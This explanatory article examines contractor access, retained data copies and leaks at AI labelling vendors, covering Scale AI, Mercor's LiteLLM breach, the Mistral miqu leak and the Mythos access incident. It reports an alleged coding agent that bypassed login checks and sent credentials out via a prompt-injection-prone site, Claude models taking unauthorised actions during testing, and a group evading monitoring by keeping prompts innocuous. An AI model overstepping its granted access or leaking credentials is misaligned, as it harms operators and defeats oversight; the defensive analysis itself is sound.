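Scale AI ran projects for some of the largest AI developers using Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that it had read thousands of pages in 85 of these documents. Some were marked "confidential", and strangers could edit some of them. They included at least seven instruction manuals for Google's work, which described problems with its chatbot Bard, such as trouble with complex questions, and how contractors should address them. Scale had tried to hide which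 developer the work was for, but some files still had Google's branding.

Ticong reports that the documents also covered Meta and xAI. Meta's files contained labelled audio clips for training a chatbot's speech and standards for how expressive it should be. The xAI files described at least ten projects, including "Project Xylophone", which had 700 prompts meant to improve the chatbot's conversation on a wide range of topics. The spreadsheets with performance labels also exposed Scale's own contractors, listing thousands of people, many with their private Gmail addresses.

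Two workers told Business Insider that they could still open old projects they had worked on, some of which were still receiving updates with the client's requests. Access had outlasted the work at this labelling vendor, and the updates made that worse because the link kept showing the workers the current version. A copy of a manual saved on their last day would have become less accurate as the developer changed its plans.

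It would be hard to call these two workers intruders, because nobody seems to have withdrawn their permission and the documents were open to everyone. In the Supreme Court's terms, the gate was up. A developer that wants to treat this kind of reading as unauthorised first needs its vendor to close the documents to people who have left.

Instead of using open links, a company can name the people who may read each document, but this takes longer. Ticong's article connects Scale's use of open links with a rush to work quickly. If 500 workers need 85 documents, a supervisor who adds every person to every document has to make 42,500 entries and remove them as people leave. An open link takes a few seconds to create and also works for people who join later.

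A supervisor can avoid most of that effort by giving a group called "Project Xylophone workers" permission to open the documents, then adding each worker to the group once and removing her once. This is harder when workers use private email addresses, as many of Scale's apparently did. The vendor can remove such an address from the group, but it can't disable the address or require its owner to use a second factor.

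After the report, Scale said it was investigating, and it stopped users from publicly sharing documents from the systems it managed. AllMind AI's *Scale AI locked down Big Tech client documents*, a brief summary of Business Insider's follow-up, says that Scale secured thousands of documents and that this disrupted contractors' work. Closing open links all at once would be expected to cause such disruption, because the same link works for former and current contractors. Scale couldn't shut out only the former contractors until it had worked out who was still on each project.

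According to TechBriefly, five current and former contractors confirmed how widespread the practice was, but there was no indication that the open files had led to a breach. That is only modest reassurance, because the owner of a document that people can open without logging in has a poor record of who has read it. A competitor could have read Google's manuals without anybody noticing. Still, the public evidence in the Scale AI case shows exposure and retained access, and doesn't establish a hack or a theft.

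### An AI agent with a worker's password

A worker may also leave an AI agent running, which is a model that carries out tasks by itself, such as writing and running code. Suppose Ruth gives an agent her login so that it can tidy up data overnight. The agent logs in, gets its own session token, and may also create an API key or rent a cloud server to finish the job. If it runs on that server, it continues after she closes her laptop. When the vendor disables her account, the agent can no longer log in as Ruth, but the key and the server may keep working because neither depends on her password.

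A vendor can reduce this risk by giving every agent its own account, with few permissions, a short expiry date and a named person responsible for it. When that person leaves, an administrator can look up which agents were hers and what they created. This doesn't cover agents that workers connect without telling anyone.

WIRED reported on 29 October 2026 that a contractor from the consulting firm Accenture had connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to a Defense Department system used by several intelligence agencies. The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (2026) summarises the allegations, which came from unnamed sources. The contractor wanted to automate writing code and setting up cloud servers, and gave the agent their login credentials. This gave it administrative access and let it bypass the security checks in the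 normal login process. It ran for two months before anyone identified it.

The agent also appears to have sent the contractor's credentials, other passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. A US standards agency had flagged that website for a flaw that could let attackers slip instructions to a coding agent and steal credentials, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026). There is no public evidence that anyone exploited the flaw here. The network handles unclassified but restricted information, and the reporting doesn't establish that anyone reached classified systems.

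Accenture told WIRED that an independent investigation had found the allegations to be "without merit" and that it had met its legal and contractual obligations. It didn't name the investigators, and IBTimes UK notes that it didn't clarify whether it was denying that the agent had been connected. The Pentagon declined to comment. One of WIRED's sources said that Accenture's staff had not treated the connection as urgent once they discovered it, according to TechRadar's *'It’s 100 percent a national security threat'*. It is difficult to judge who is right because the sources are anonymous and the investigation is unpublished.

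In WIRED's account, the contractor was still working on the system, so this is not a case of access that outlasted an engagement, but it suggests how delegated access could. If nobody noticed the agent in two months of daily work, nobody would have known to switch it off had the contractor left during that time. If the credentials did reach an outside website, somebody would also have had to change every password the agent had sent.

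## Data and model copies that contractors keep

Retained copies are the material that a contractor still holds after the engagement, such as model weights or the folder of conversations on Ruth's laptop. They are as hard to recall as the network map that the agent had apparently sent with the stolen passwords. Changing the passwords would have made the stolen ones useless, but nobody could have recalled the map.

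When Ruth opens a conversation on the labelling platform, the vendor's server checks whether she is allowed to see it, and blocks her once her access has been revoked. She can still open the copies saved on her laptop without contacting the server, so the vendor has no log of whether she has read the files, sold them or lost the laptop.

### Where the copies are

Ruth knows about the folder she made, but she may have forgotten the photos she took of the guide's pages to read on the bus. She also may not know that her laptop's backup program copied the folder to her private cloud storage, where old versions can remain after she deletes the original.

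The vendor makes copies too, some of them by accident. Some vendors require workers to run software that takes a screenshot every few minutes, to check the hours they bill. If a worker has a ChatGPT user's conversation open, the screenshot includes it. With 500 workers, 30 hours a week each and a screenshot every five minutes, the vendor would collect 180,000 screenshots a week. It would keep them with its timesheets, possibly for years in case of a dispute over pay, and an administrator deleting a project's data may not check there. The main advantage of having workers label inside the developer's own software is that the vendor doesn't hold the data, and screenshots weaken that advantage.

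Chat channels and support tickets also collect project material. TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages* reports that Mercor's help pages list Slack, the online database Airtable and the note-sharing service Notion among the tools for its projects. A worker who can't decide how to score a reply will paste it into the channel and ask. Removing her from the channel later stops her from reading it, but everyone else with access, including any intruder, still can.

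Backups keep files that people think they have deleted. Suppose a vendor backs up its systems every night and keeps each backup for 90 days. If it deletes a project's files a week after the project ends, the last nightly backup containing them expires about 97 days after the project's end. If it also keeps one backup a month for a year, some of the files could last more than a year. If a server fails and an engineer restores it from a backup that still contains the files, they come back unless someone has kept a list of what to delete again.

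Subcontractors may also hold copies. On Project Lily, one firm recruited some of the reviewers and another handled their pay. A vendor may also use outside companies for storage or transcription. The developer usually has a contract only with the main vendor and may not know who else has its files.

### Controls on copying

The strictest common control is a remote desktop. Ruth's laptop displays the screen of a computer in a data centre, where the files stay. The vendor disables downloading, printing and copying text to her laptop. When the vendor closes her session, her laptop should hold no project files.

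A contractor using a remote desktop can still photograph the screen with her phone. At one photograph every five seconds, she could take 720 in an hour, which is enough to copy a 40-page guide but far too few to copy a dataset of a million conversations. Remote desktops are therefore much better at preventing bulk copying than at protecting a short secret document. They also need a good internet connection, and they don't help when a customer needs a model on its own servers.

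Encryption can make copies that the vendor has lost track of unreadable. The vendor encrypts a project's files with a key that it keeps on a separate server, and a worker's program has to fetch the key each time it opens a file. When the project ends, the vendor destroys the key, and nobody can read the encrypted copies any more, even those in a backup that can't be edited. Each project needs its own key, because destroying a shared one would also lock the files of projects still running. However, a program has to decrypt a file to display it, so anything Ruth saved or photographed at that moment remains readable, and so does a reply that she pasted into Slack.

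A developer can also give each worker a slightly different copy of the guide, so that it can trace a leaked copy to the person who leaked it. One worker's copy might say "begin" where another's says "start". Two choices at each of 13 places give 8,192 versions, enough for a project with 5,000 workers. These wording differences survive a photograph, unlike hidden data in the file. If the leaker publishes only an extract containing six of the 13 places, the developer can still narrow the 5,000 workers down to about 78.

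Two workers can compare their copies to find the differences, then mix the versions, perhaps so that the result points to someone innocent. Mathematicians have designed codes that can still identify at least one member of such a group, but the number of marks required grows roughly with the square of the group's size. A worker acting alone can defeat the marks by having a chatbot rewrite the guide. The marks only help to find a leaker after a leak, though they may deter workers who know about them.

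### Deletion and the duty to delete

A developer can ask a vendor to delete all its copies of the developer's data and models and to certify the deletion in writing. A useful certificate lists the systems searched, the files removed and the date the last backup expires, and lets an auditor check these details. It can show that particular copies are gone, but others may remain because the vendor can only search places it knows about.

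Even a conscientious vendor may miss a copy when deleting a file. If the file exists in eight places and the vendor has a 95 per cent chance of clearing each one, the chance of clearing all eight is about 66 per cent, assuming the misses are independent. Making fewer copies would help more than a stricter deletion certificate. With three places, the chance rises to about 86 per cent.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, a developer that sends users' conversations to a vendor for labelling would normally be the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data. The vendor would be the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Under Article 28(3)(g), their contract must require the vendor to delete or return all the personal data when its services end, whichever the developer chooses. The vendor must also delete existing copies,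 unless EU or national law requires it to store them. Article 28(4) extends the same obligations to subcontractors that process the data.

This is the clearest legal rule on retained copies, but it has gaps. It covers only personal data, so a project guide or model weights may fall outside it. It sets no deadline in days, so the contract has to set one, and OpenAI's supplier terms include their own retention rules. The duty begins when the services end, so a vendor with a long contract could argue that it may keep data from a finished project until the whole contract is over. The rule also applies only to data that the vendor handles for someone else. A vendor that collects its own workers' passports and interview recordings is probably the controller of that data. It has to follow the regulation's general rule against keeping personal data longer than necessary, which leaves more room for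 argument.

### The attack on Mercor

A thief can steal copies from the vendor even if every contractor is honest. This happened to Mercor in March 2026, in an attack that began with two pieces of third-party software.

According to TechInformed, attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, a program that checks code for security flaws, on 19 March. LiteLLM, a free tool that connects programs to many different AI models, used Trivy when preparing its releases. LiteLLM's developers believe the attackers obtained the credentials to publish software in LiteLLM's name through Trivy (*Security Update*, 2026). On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious LiteLLM releases, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python software. PyPI blocked the releases after about 40 minutes.

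That was long enough to reach many companies. Programmers download LiteLLM nearly 95 million times a month, according to TechInformed. That averages about 88,000 downloads every 40 minutes, though many of those would have been of older, safe versions. The malicious code searched a computer for cloud credentials, database passwords and other keys, then sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. In release 1.82.8 it could run whenever the computer started Python, even if nobody was using LiteLLM. LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed either release to treat every credential on the machine as stolen and replace it.

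Mercor told its workers in a letter dated 25 June, *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), that the malware had let an intruder into some of its systems between 24 and 30 March, and that the intruder had downloaded data. It also said it had "quickly detected and blocked the activity". The dates suggest the intruder may have had access for up to six days, even though LiteLLM had posted a public warning by 25 March.

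By 1 April Mercor had become the first organisation to publicly confirm that it was a victim of these attacks, according to SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks security threats. Researchers attribute the attacks to a group called TeamPCP. Lapsus$, an older extortion gang, then claimed to have Mercor's data, and it was unclear how the gang had got it. Nolan reports that TeamPCP was thought to have begun working with Lapsus$ and other extortion groups.

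### What the attackers took

Lapsus$ claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data. It published samples that appeared to include Slack data, internal tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The law firm Hausfeld, which is suing Mercor, gives a breakdown of the claimed data on its page *Mercor Data Breach*. The firm's complaint took that breakdown from public reports.

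| Claimed contents | Claimed size |
|---|---|
| Video and identity checks, including interview recordings and government identity documents | about 3 terabytes |
| Source code and data from internal systems | about 939 gigabytes |
| Candidate records, including résumés, contact details and Social Security numbers | about 211 gigabytes |

The attackers' figures add up to about 4.15 terabytes, and more than 70% of that is video and identity data. So even by their account, most of the data by size concerned workers and applicants rather than AI developers. Size is a poor measure of value, though, since an hour of video takes up far more space than a project guide. Mercor had not validated the four-terabyte claim by 6 April, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), and Mercor's later findings give no total.

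Mercor (2026) published those findings on 25 June, after an investigation with Google's security firm Mandiant and others. It reported that the breach affected sensitive information for only a "very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and that there was no evidence the data had been used for fraud. Lisa Gill, who sued on 1 April, alleges that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*. That would be about 0.8 per cent of the experts, so her figure and Mercor's description could both be right.

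Mercor's clients stood to lose their training data and the details of unreleased projects. A competitor with a project's Slack messages could learn which skills a developer was trying to teach its model and where the model was failing. Leaked Mercor information also reportedly helped outsiders find Mythos, an Anthropic model with restricted access. Mercor describes the effect on customer information as "very limited", because many customers have the work done on their own platforms. This is plausible, and a good argument for developers to run the platform themselves. But Mercor's explanation doesn't account for project material in Slack or in pictures of workers' screens, and the company gave its detailed findings only to the customers concerned.

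### How the clients reacted

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely while it investigated. OpenAI continued its current projects but was investigating whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data, and other large developers were reconsidering their work with Mercor, according to the WIRED report that TechRepublic summarises. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta later said it had ended its work with Mercor as part of a security review. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) also says that Mercor lost Meta's business because of the breach.

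This is hard to reconcile with Mercor's statement in June that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us". Perhaps Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab, or Meta announced its decision later. Mercor also didn't say in its update what happened to any Meta material it still held. If Meta left, Mercor should have returned or deleted that material, and would first have had to find it in the tools where workers had pasted it.

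The breach doesn't seem to have done lasting damage to Mercor's standing with investors. In November the company raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, twice that of a year earlier, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026).

### The workers' lawsuits

Workers began suing on 1 April. HR Dive counted at least four proposed class actions that month in the federal court for Northern California, all by independent contractors. By 23 April there were at least seven, according to a Wall Street Journal report that PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) summarises.

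The plaintiffs suing Mercor allege that the attackers obtained interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. Those in *Ananthula v. Mercor.io Corporation*, which Hausfeld and another firm filed on 21 April, allege that the screenshots came from Insightful, a monitoring program. If they are right, the attackers may also have obtained clients' material, even where the clients ran their own platforms, because the screenshots would show whatever the worker had open. Mercor has called the claims in the lawsuits "speculative" and says it strongly disputes them.

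One proposed class action, brought by applicants and workers, relies on an Illinois law about employers that use AI to analyse video interviews. Bloomberg Law's *AI talent recruiter Mercor hit with suit over March data breach* reports that the suit also names LiteLLM and another supplier, Delve AI, as defendants. Under the Illinois law, an employer must delete an interview within 30 days and tell everyone who received it to delete their copies, including backups, but only if the applicant asks. Someone who did two interviews for a vendor and never heard back may not remember that the recordings exist.

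Mercor has offered two years of free credit monitoring to the workers it notified, who must enrol by 1 October 2026. The monitoring may help someone whose Social Security number leaked, but it does little about a leaked recording of a person's face and voice, because they can't be replaced like a bank card.

### Did the breach include old data?

Nobody has established publicly whether the stolen files included data from finished projects or departed workers. Gill alleges that Mercor left both "current and former" contract workers exposed, but she filed her suit before Mercor finished investigating. Mercor's letters address everyone as "Valued Expert", and the public sample leaves blank the space for each person's stolen data. Mercor's findings also don't distinguish current clients' projects from completed ones.

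There is better evidence that Mercor held old records. It hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025 but counts nearly five million experts, so the great majority can't have been working for it when the attackers got in. Many had probably only applied. TechInformed notes that, according to Mercor's documentation, the company stores interview recordings and transcripts internally. It therefore seems very likely that Mercor still had information about people whose work had ended or never begun, though their records may not have been among those stolen.

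The attackers in the Mercor breach used malware in an active vendor's software, and no former worker's account played a known part. So on the public evidence, it was not a case of contractor access that lasted too long, although people sometimes cite it as one. The breach does show why a client should care about copies of its data and models held by a vendor it no longer uses. Those copies are only as safe as the vendor's current security, over which a former client has little influence.

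### A leaked Mistral model

Losing a copy of a model is worse than losing most documents, because whoever has the weights can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge. In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and people soon noticed that it closely resembled models from Mistral, a French developer. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. He said it was an old model that Mistral had trained from Meta's Llama 2 so that the company could start working quickly with a few customers.

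The leaked version was quantised, meaning someone had rounded the model's numbers to make the file smaller. At four bits each, 70 billion numbers take up about 35 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Mensch also said that the copy was watermarked, but he didn't say whether the watermark had helped Mistral trace the leak.

Mistral could have revoked all of the customer's logins without affecting the file. Nothing public indicates that the customer's engagement had ended, so the leak probably came from someone with current access rather than from a copy kept after access ended. But that person could have posted the same file just as easily a year after the contract expired. Handing over weights is therefore much riskier for a developer than letting a customer or tester use the model through an API.

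### Old data at Mixpanel

Mixpanel is an analytics company that records how people use websites and apps. In November 2025 an attacker broke into part of its systems and exported data about some users of OpenAI's API, including names, email addresses and approximate locations. OpenAI said the data contained no chats, passwords or API keys, and it stopped using Mixpanel. OpenAI was still a customer when the theft happened, so its part of the incident did not involve access or data kept after a contract ended.

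A former customer's experience is more relevant. In December 2025, extortionists threatened to publish the viewing and search histories of Pornhub's paying members. Pornhub attributed the data to the Mixpanel breach and said it had not worked with Mixpanel since 2021. Mixpanel disputed this, telling the news site BleepingComputer that it had found no sign that the data came from its November breach, and that an employee account at Pornhub's parent company had last accessed the data in 2023.

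It remains unclear who lost the data. But if both companies are right about their dates, Mixpanel still held a former client's records two years after the work ended, and the client, rather than the contractor, still had an account that could open them. Deleting the records in 2021 would have removed Mixpanel as a possible source of the leak, whoever was to blame for it.

### Work from earlier jobs

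AI developers can also receive files that contractors have kept from other companies. In January 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI and Handshake, a vendor that supplies it with expert workers, were asking contractors to upload real work from their current and past jobs. OpenAI wanted to use this work to compare its AI agents with human professionals. The instructions were to upload the actual file, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck, rather than a summary.

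OpenAI told the workers to remove confidential and personal information before uploading anything, and pointed them to a ChatGPT tool that could help. But the workers are paid to upload, and they may not know what their former employers consider secret. Removing the names from a pricing model doesn't make the prices less confidential. Evan Brown, an intellectual property lawyer, told WIRED that a developer taking this approach was putting itself at great risk because it had to trust its contractors to judge what was confidential. According to PYMNTS, some of the plaintiffs suing Mercor allege that it trained clients' models on material that other companies may own.

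WIRED's report doesn't establish that anyone uploaded a former employer's secrets. If someone did, the employer would be in a weaker position than a developer whose vendor has kept its files. The employer may have closed the worker's account on her last day without knowing that she kept files. It also has no contract with OpenAI or Handshake that would let it demand a list of what they hold or proof of deletion.

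## What former contractors know, and the Mythos case

A contractor who has kept no files still leaves with what she remembers. Months after her project ended, Ruth could tell a competitor roughly how the client wanted replies scored and which questions its chatbot handled badly. She also remembers a few project code names and has a fair idea of how the developer names its test models, from the addresses in her script. Nobody can revoke this knowledge like a password or check that she has forgotten it.

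How much harm a former contractor's knowledge could do depends on who wants it. Grading rules are most useful to a rival developer, though an applicant for the next project could also use them to pass its entrance test. Someone trying to get a chatbot to do what it should refuse would be more interested in the weaknesses testers found. Code names and naming patterns are dull by themselves, but an outsider can use them to work out what to search for and where.

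Much of this knowledge goes out of date. A developer can fix a weakness in its next model and may change its guide every week. Naming patterns tend to last longer because an engineer who changes one has to update every program that uses it.

### What a worker may use elsewhere

Ruth may take her general skills to any employer, but not a client's trade secrets. US federal law defines a trade secret as information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret, and that has economic value because other people don't know it and can't readily find it out (Beck Reed Riden, *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*). *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, lists code, model architectures, training data and optimisation methods among an AI company's secrets.

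Suppose Ruth has become good at spotting confident but wrong answers. That is a skill, even though she acquired it while the client was paying her. If the guide told her to take two points off any reply that opens with an apology, that rule may be a secret. Other knowledge is harder to classify. After thousands of comparisons, she may have noticed that the client preferred short answers, and she can hardly forget this when a new employer asks her what makes a reply good.

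The owner's carelessness also matters, because a developer would struggle to prove that it took reasonable measures if its vendor, like Scale AI, kept the guide in a document that anyone with the link could open. Memorising a secret rather than copying it is not necessarily a defence. Washington State's Supreme Court held in 1999 that the law can protect a client list that a departing employee has only memorised.

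Courts are more willing to stop people using secrets than to stop them working. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act doesn't allow a judge to keep someone out of a job, and any conditions a judge puts on the job must be based on evidence of threatened misuse, not just on what the person knows. In February 2026 a judge found that three former employees of the software company Palantir had probably broken confidentiality and non-solicitation agreements in founding an AI startup. The judge could have stopped them working there but didn't, according to Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Gets Partial Win in Fight With Ex-Workers at AI Startup* (2026).

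### Scale AI's suit against Mercor

On 3 September 2025 Scale AI sued its rival Mercor and Eugene Ling, Scale's former head of engagement management, who had joined Mercor the month before. According to Claims Journal (2025), the suit alleges that Ling downloaded more than 100 customer strategy documents and other confidential files to his personal Google Drive while he was in touch with Mercor. Field reports in *Scale AI still exists and it's suing an ex-employee over corporate espionage* that Ling allegedly met Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, while still working at Scale, and downloaded many of the files the next day.

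Scale also alleges that before Ling left, he pitched Mercor to one of Scale's largest customers, which the complaint calls "Customer A". Many of the documents concerned this customer. When Ling told a Customer A employee that he was staying in the data business, the employee reportedly asked whether he meant Mercor. Scale says Mercor then had him work on Customer A's account.

Mercor's co-founder, Surya Midha, said the company had no interest in Scale's secrets and had never opened the "old documents" on Ling's drive. Ling wrote on social media that he had "never used" the files and had no "nefarious intent", according to Gizmodo's *AI Startups and the Case of the Allegedly Missing Trade Secrets*. Both sides therefore accept that he had some of Scale's files, but they disagree about why and whether anyone used them. They may also disagree about when he took them, since Midha called them old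 and the complaint, as quoted in *Scale AI versus Mercor* (Combs, 2025), dates the theft to "the weeks leading up to his departure". The storage service's records ought to show when he took them.

Six days before the suit, Mercor had offered to have Ling destroy the files. Scale objected that this "would be destroying key evidence", as Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) reports. Any company that discovers a retained copy wants it gone but may need it as evidence. One solution is for both sides to hire an independent specialist, who makes a sealed copy for the court and then deletes the files from the worker's account.

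The case is hard because Ling would keep what he knew even if every file were deleted. According to Combs, his LinkedIn profile lists him at Scale from 2019 to 2021 and again from 2023 to 2025. After that long, he would presumably know who at Customer A chose its suppliers and what they disliked about Scale. Knowing how to win over such a customer is an ordinary sales skill, but the price Scale planned to offer next year could well be a secret. He could use both the skill and the secret in a phone call, and no log would record which one won the business. The downloads are much easier to prove because each has a date and a file name.

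Scale also has to connect Mercor itself to any theft, and another suit in the same federal court shows how difficult that can be. Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of poaching its employees to obtain trade secrets. One of them, engineer Xuechen Li, had allegedly copied files after agreeing to join OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026, concluding that xAI had sued the wrong party even if the thefts were significant, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026).

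She dismissed an amended version on 15 June because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take anything, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that she also reasoned that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. xAI has appealed, and its brief argues that she improperly discounted supporting allegations from its former employees, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026).

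Scale's allegations against Mercor look stronger than xAI's against OpenAI, because they include meetings with the chief executive and a sales pitch on Mercor's behalf while Ling was still at Scale. If the case concerned a model rather than a customer, Scale would also have the problem of proving that the developer used the stolen secret. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* predicts that this will be among the hardest questions in such cases. For instance, a stolen grading rule might slightly change a chatbot's behavior, but a competitor could have arrived at the same behavior independently.

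There is no public sign of a ruling or settlement in Scale's case. Law360's case page, *Scale AI, Inc. v. Mercor.io Corporation et al* (2025), lists coverage only of the filing, so Scale's claims remain allegations. Ling was an employee, and he allegedly took the files while his job still gave him access to them. Scale does not allege that he kept access after leaving, so closing his account the moment he resigned would not have prevented the dispute.

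### How a private group reached Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. Anthropic gave access to large companies such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase through a programme called Project Glasswing. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, according to Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026). Anthropic wanted them to fix their software before attackers had a similar model.

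Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day it was announced. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) attributes this to one unnamed person and to documents Bloomberg had seen. Hackread adds that the group supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. This is fairly good evidence that the group had access to the model, but the explanation of how it got access seems to depend mainly on the unnamed person's account.

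The forum was a Discord channel whose members hunt for information about unreleased models. They use bots to search public websites for details that Anthropic and other developers have left exposed. One member worked for an outside contractor and had permission to use some of Anthropic's models and evaluation software, according to Bloomberg's report, as excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*.

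The group guessed Mythos's online address from the format Anthropic had used for other models. The source said the Mercor breach had revealed details of this format. According to Tom's Hardware, the contractor then gave the others access to the model. The group seems to have needed both the guess and the contractor's access, because a request would normally require a working credential as well as the right address.

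The group mostly kept to harmless tasks, such as building simple websites, and avoided questions about cybersecurity so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the group still had access when Bloomberg published its report on 21 April, so it had the model for at least two weeks. The source also claimed that the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models, but nobody has confirmed this.

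Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had detected nothing outside that environment and no compromise of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. These findings don't rule out misuse of the model, because someone can misuse it through a vendor's connection without breaking into the developer's systems. There is no suggestion that the group obtained the model weights, so Anthropic could end its access by closing the connection.

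Anthropic hasn't named the vendor and doesn't appear to have published its investigation's findings. In August it described security changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), but presented them as a response to later incidents, in which Claude models themselves took unauthorised actions on real systems during testing.

### Had the contractor's work ended?

Slashdot's extract of Bloomberg's reporting on the Mythos case doesn't say that the group member's work or permission had ended, though people sometimes cite the case as an example of access that outlasted its purpose. Breached Company's *Mythos Inside* (2026), which attributes its account to Bloomberg, describes the member as a contractor "whose credentials still functioned", and "still" suggests that they should have stopped working. *Mythos Inside* also dates the launch to 10 April, but Tech Brew's *A random Discord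 group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* (2026) reports that the group said it got in on 7 April, which was the day of the announcement.

Most of the evidence suggests a current engagement. Bloomberg's source used the present tense, saying the member "has permission" to access Anthropic's models. Hackread describes the person as "currently employed" at the contractor, and The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* also uses the present tense. Both outlets were summarising Bloomberg, so they are weak confirmation, but they interpreted its report the same way.

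Some doubt remains because Bloomberg also says that the member got this permission from a company for which they "have performed contract work". That could describe an evaluator who had finished one job and was waiting for the next. The vendor might have kept the account open in the meantime, or forgotten to close it. Only the vendor's or Anthropic's records could show which.

On the best-supported reading, the member had current permission to use some of Anthropic's models and went beyond it to reach one that was off limits, and the other members never had permission, so this was not a case of retained access. If the engagement was still current, revoking access faster at its end would not have prevented the incident.

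If the engagement had in fact finished before 7 April, closing the member's account would probably have blocked this route. However, Hackread says unauthorised users exploited shared accounts and API keys belonging to vendors with penetration-testing access. This detail isn't in Slashdot's extract, but if it is correct, the group might have been able to get in without the member's own account.

The case is still relevant to former contractors because the group had to know the naming format. It learned the format from leaked material, but someone who had tested an earlier model could have supplied it from memory. A former evaluator with no login and no files could help a friend who still had a login, and neither the vendor's list of closed accounts nor its deletion certificate would show this.

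### What might have kept the group out

Anthropic could have changed how it named and addressed its models once the old format had leaked. Mercor had publicly confirmed the breach by 1 April, about six days before the launch, although it isn't clear whether Anthropic knew by then what the stolen files revealed. Mythos was new to most of its users, so an unfamiliar address would presumably have disrupted them less than renaming an established model. A random 20-letter address has about 2 × 10²⁸ possible values, and knowing the old format would not help anyone guess it.

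A secret address is hard to keep secret because everyone who uses the model needs it. Sooner or later someone pastes it into a chat channel or saves it in a script, and former users remember where they saw it. Changing the address after a leak is worth doing because it makes the stolen information out of date, but the protection lasts only until the next leak.

Checking identity at the model itself would be more effective. Before Mythos answered a request, the server would check that the person was on the Mythos access list, not just that they had a valid Anthropic account. Anyone not on the list who guessed the model's address would then be refused. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* similarly says that the incident shows the risk of restricting a model through vendor environments instead of technical controls. The list for a new model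 should start empty, so that nobody gets access just because they had it for the previous model.

This kind of check fails when a vendor's workers share one company account, because permission for a single project then lets all of them use the restricted model. For the check to work, the vendor would have to send the worker's identity with each request or give each worker a separate credential. Even then, a listed worker could let friends use her open session.

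The same records would have helped to detect the group. A monitor looking for attempts to write malicious code might well have missed the group's requests for simple websites. A daily comparison of the accounts using Mythos with the accounts allowed to use it would not have depended on what the prompts contained, and could have exposed the group on the first day if the server recorded individual accounts.

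Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security firm Acalvio, told Hackread that traps should be set inside the outer defences so that an intruder's "every move becomes a signal". After a leak like Mercor's, a developer could leave fake models at the addresses that someone would guess from the old format. No legitimate user would have reason to try one, so any request would be a good sign that someone was guessing. Acalvio sells such decoys, so Varadarajan has an interest in recommending them, but they would suit this case unusually well because the group's guess followed a known pattern.

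David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought a leak "was bound to happen". He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the companies in the programme probably had access, and that each additional person made a leak more likely. If each person independently has even a small chance p of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak among n people is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which increases with n.

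| People with access | Chance of a leak if each person's is 1 in 1,000 | Chance of a leak if each person's is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 26 per cent | about 3 per cent |
| 3,000 | about 95 per cent | about 26 per cent |

These figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real chance per person. But they show that giving the model to a tenth as many people reduces the risk about as much as making each person ten times more reliable, and a developer can reduce the number of people with access in an afternoon.

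However, Lindner's argument doesn't fit the reported facts very well. He counted employees of the companies that Anthropic had chosen to receive Mythos, but the member of the Discord group reportedly got in through evaluation work for a contractor. Anthropic could have halved the number of companies in Project Glasswing without shutting that person out. The risk depended on how many people held any credential that would open Mythos once they knew its address, and Anthropic may not have known that number.

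Lindner went further and said that if a random Discord group had got in, China already had too. He offered no evidence of this, though a state certainly has more resources than a group of hobbyists. Even if a leak was likely at some point, that doesn't explain why this one began on launch day, or why it only came to light through a journalist's report two weeks later.

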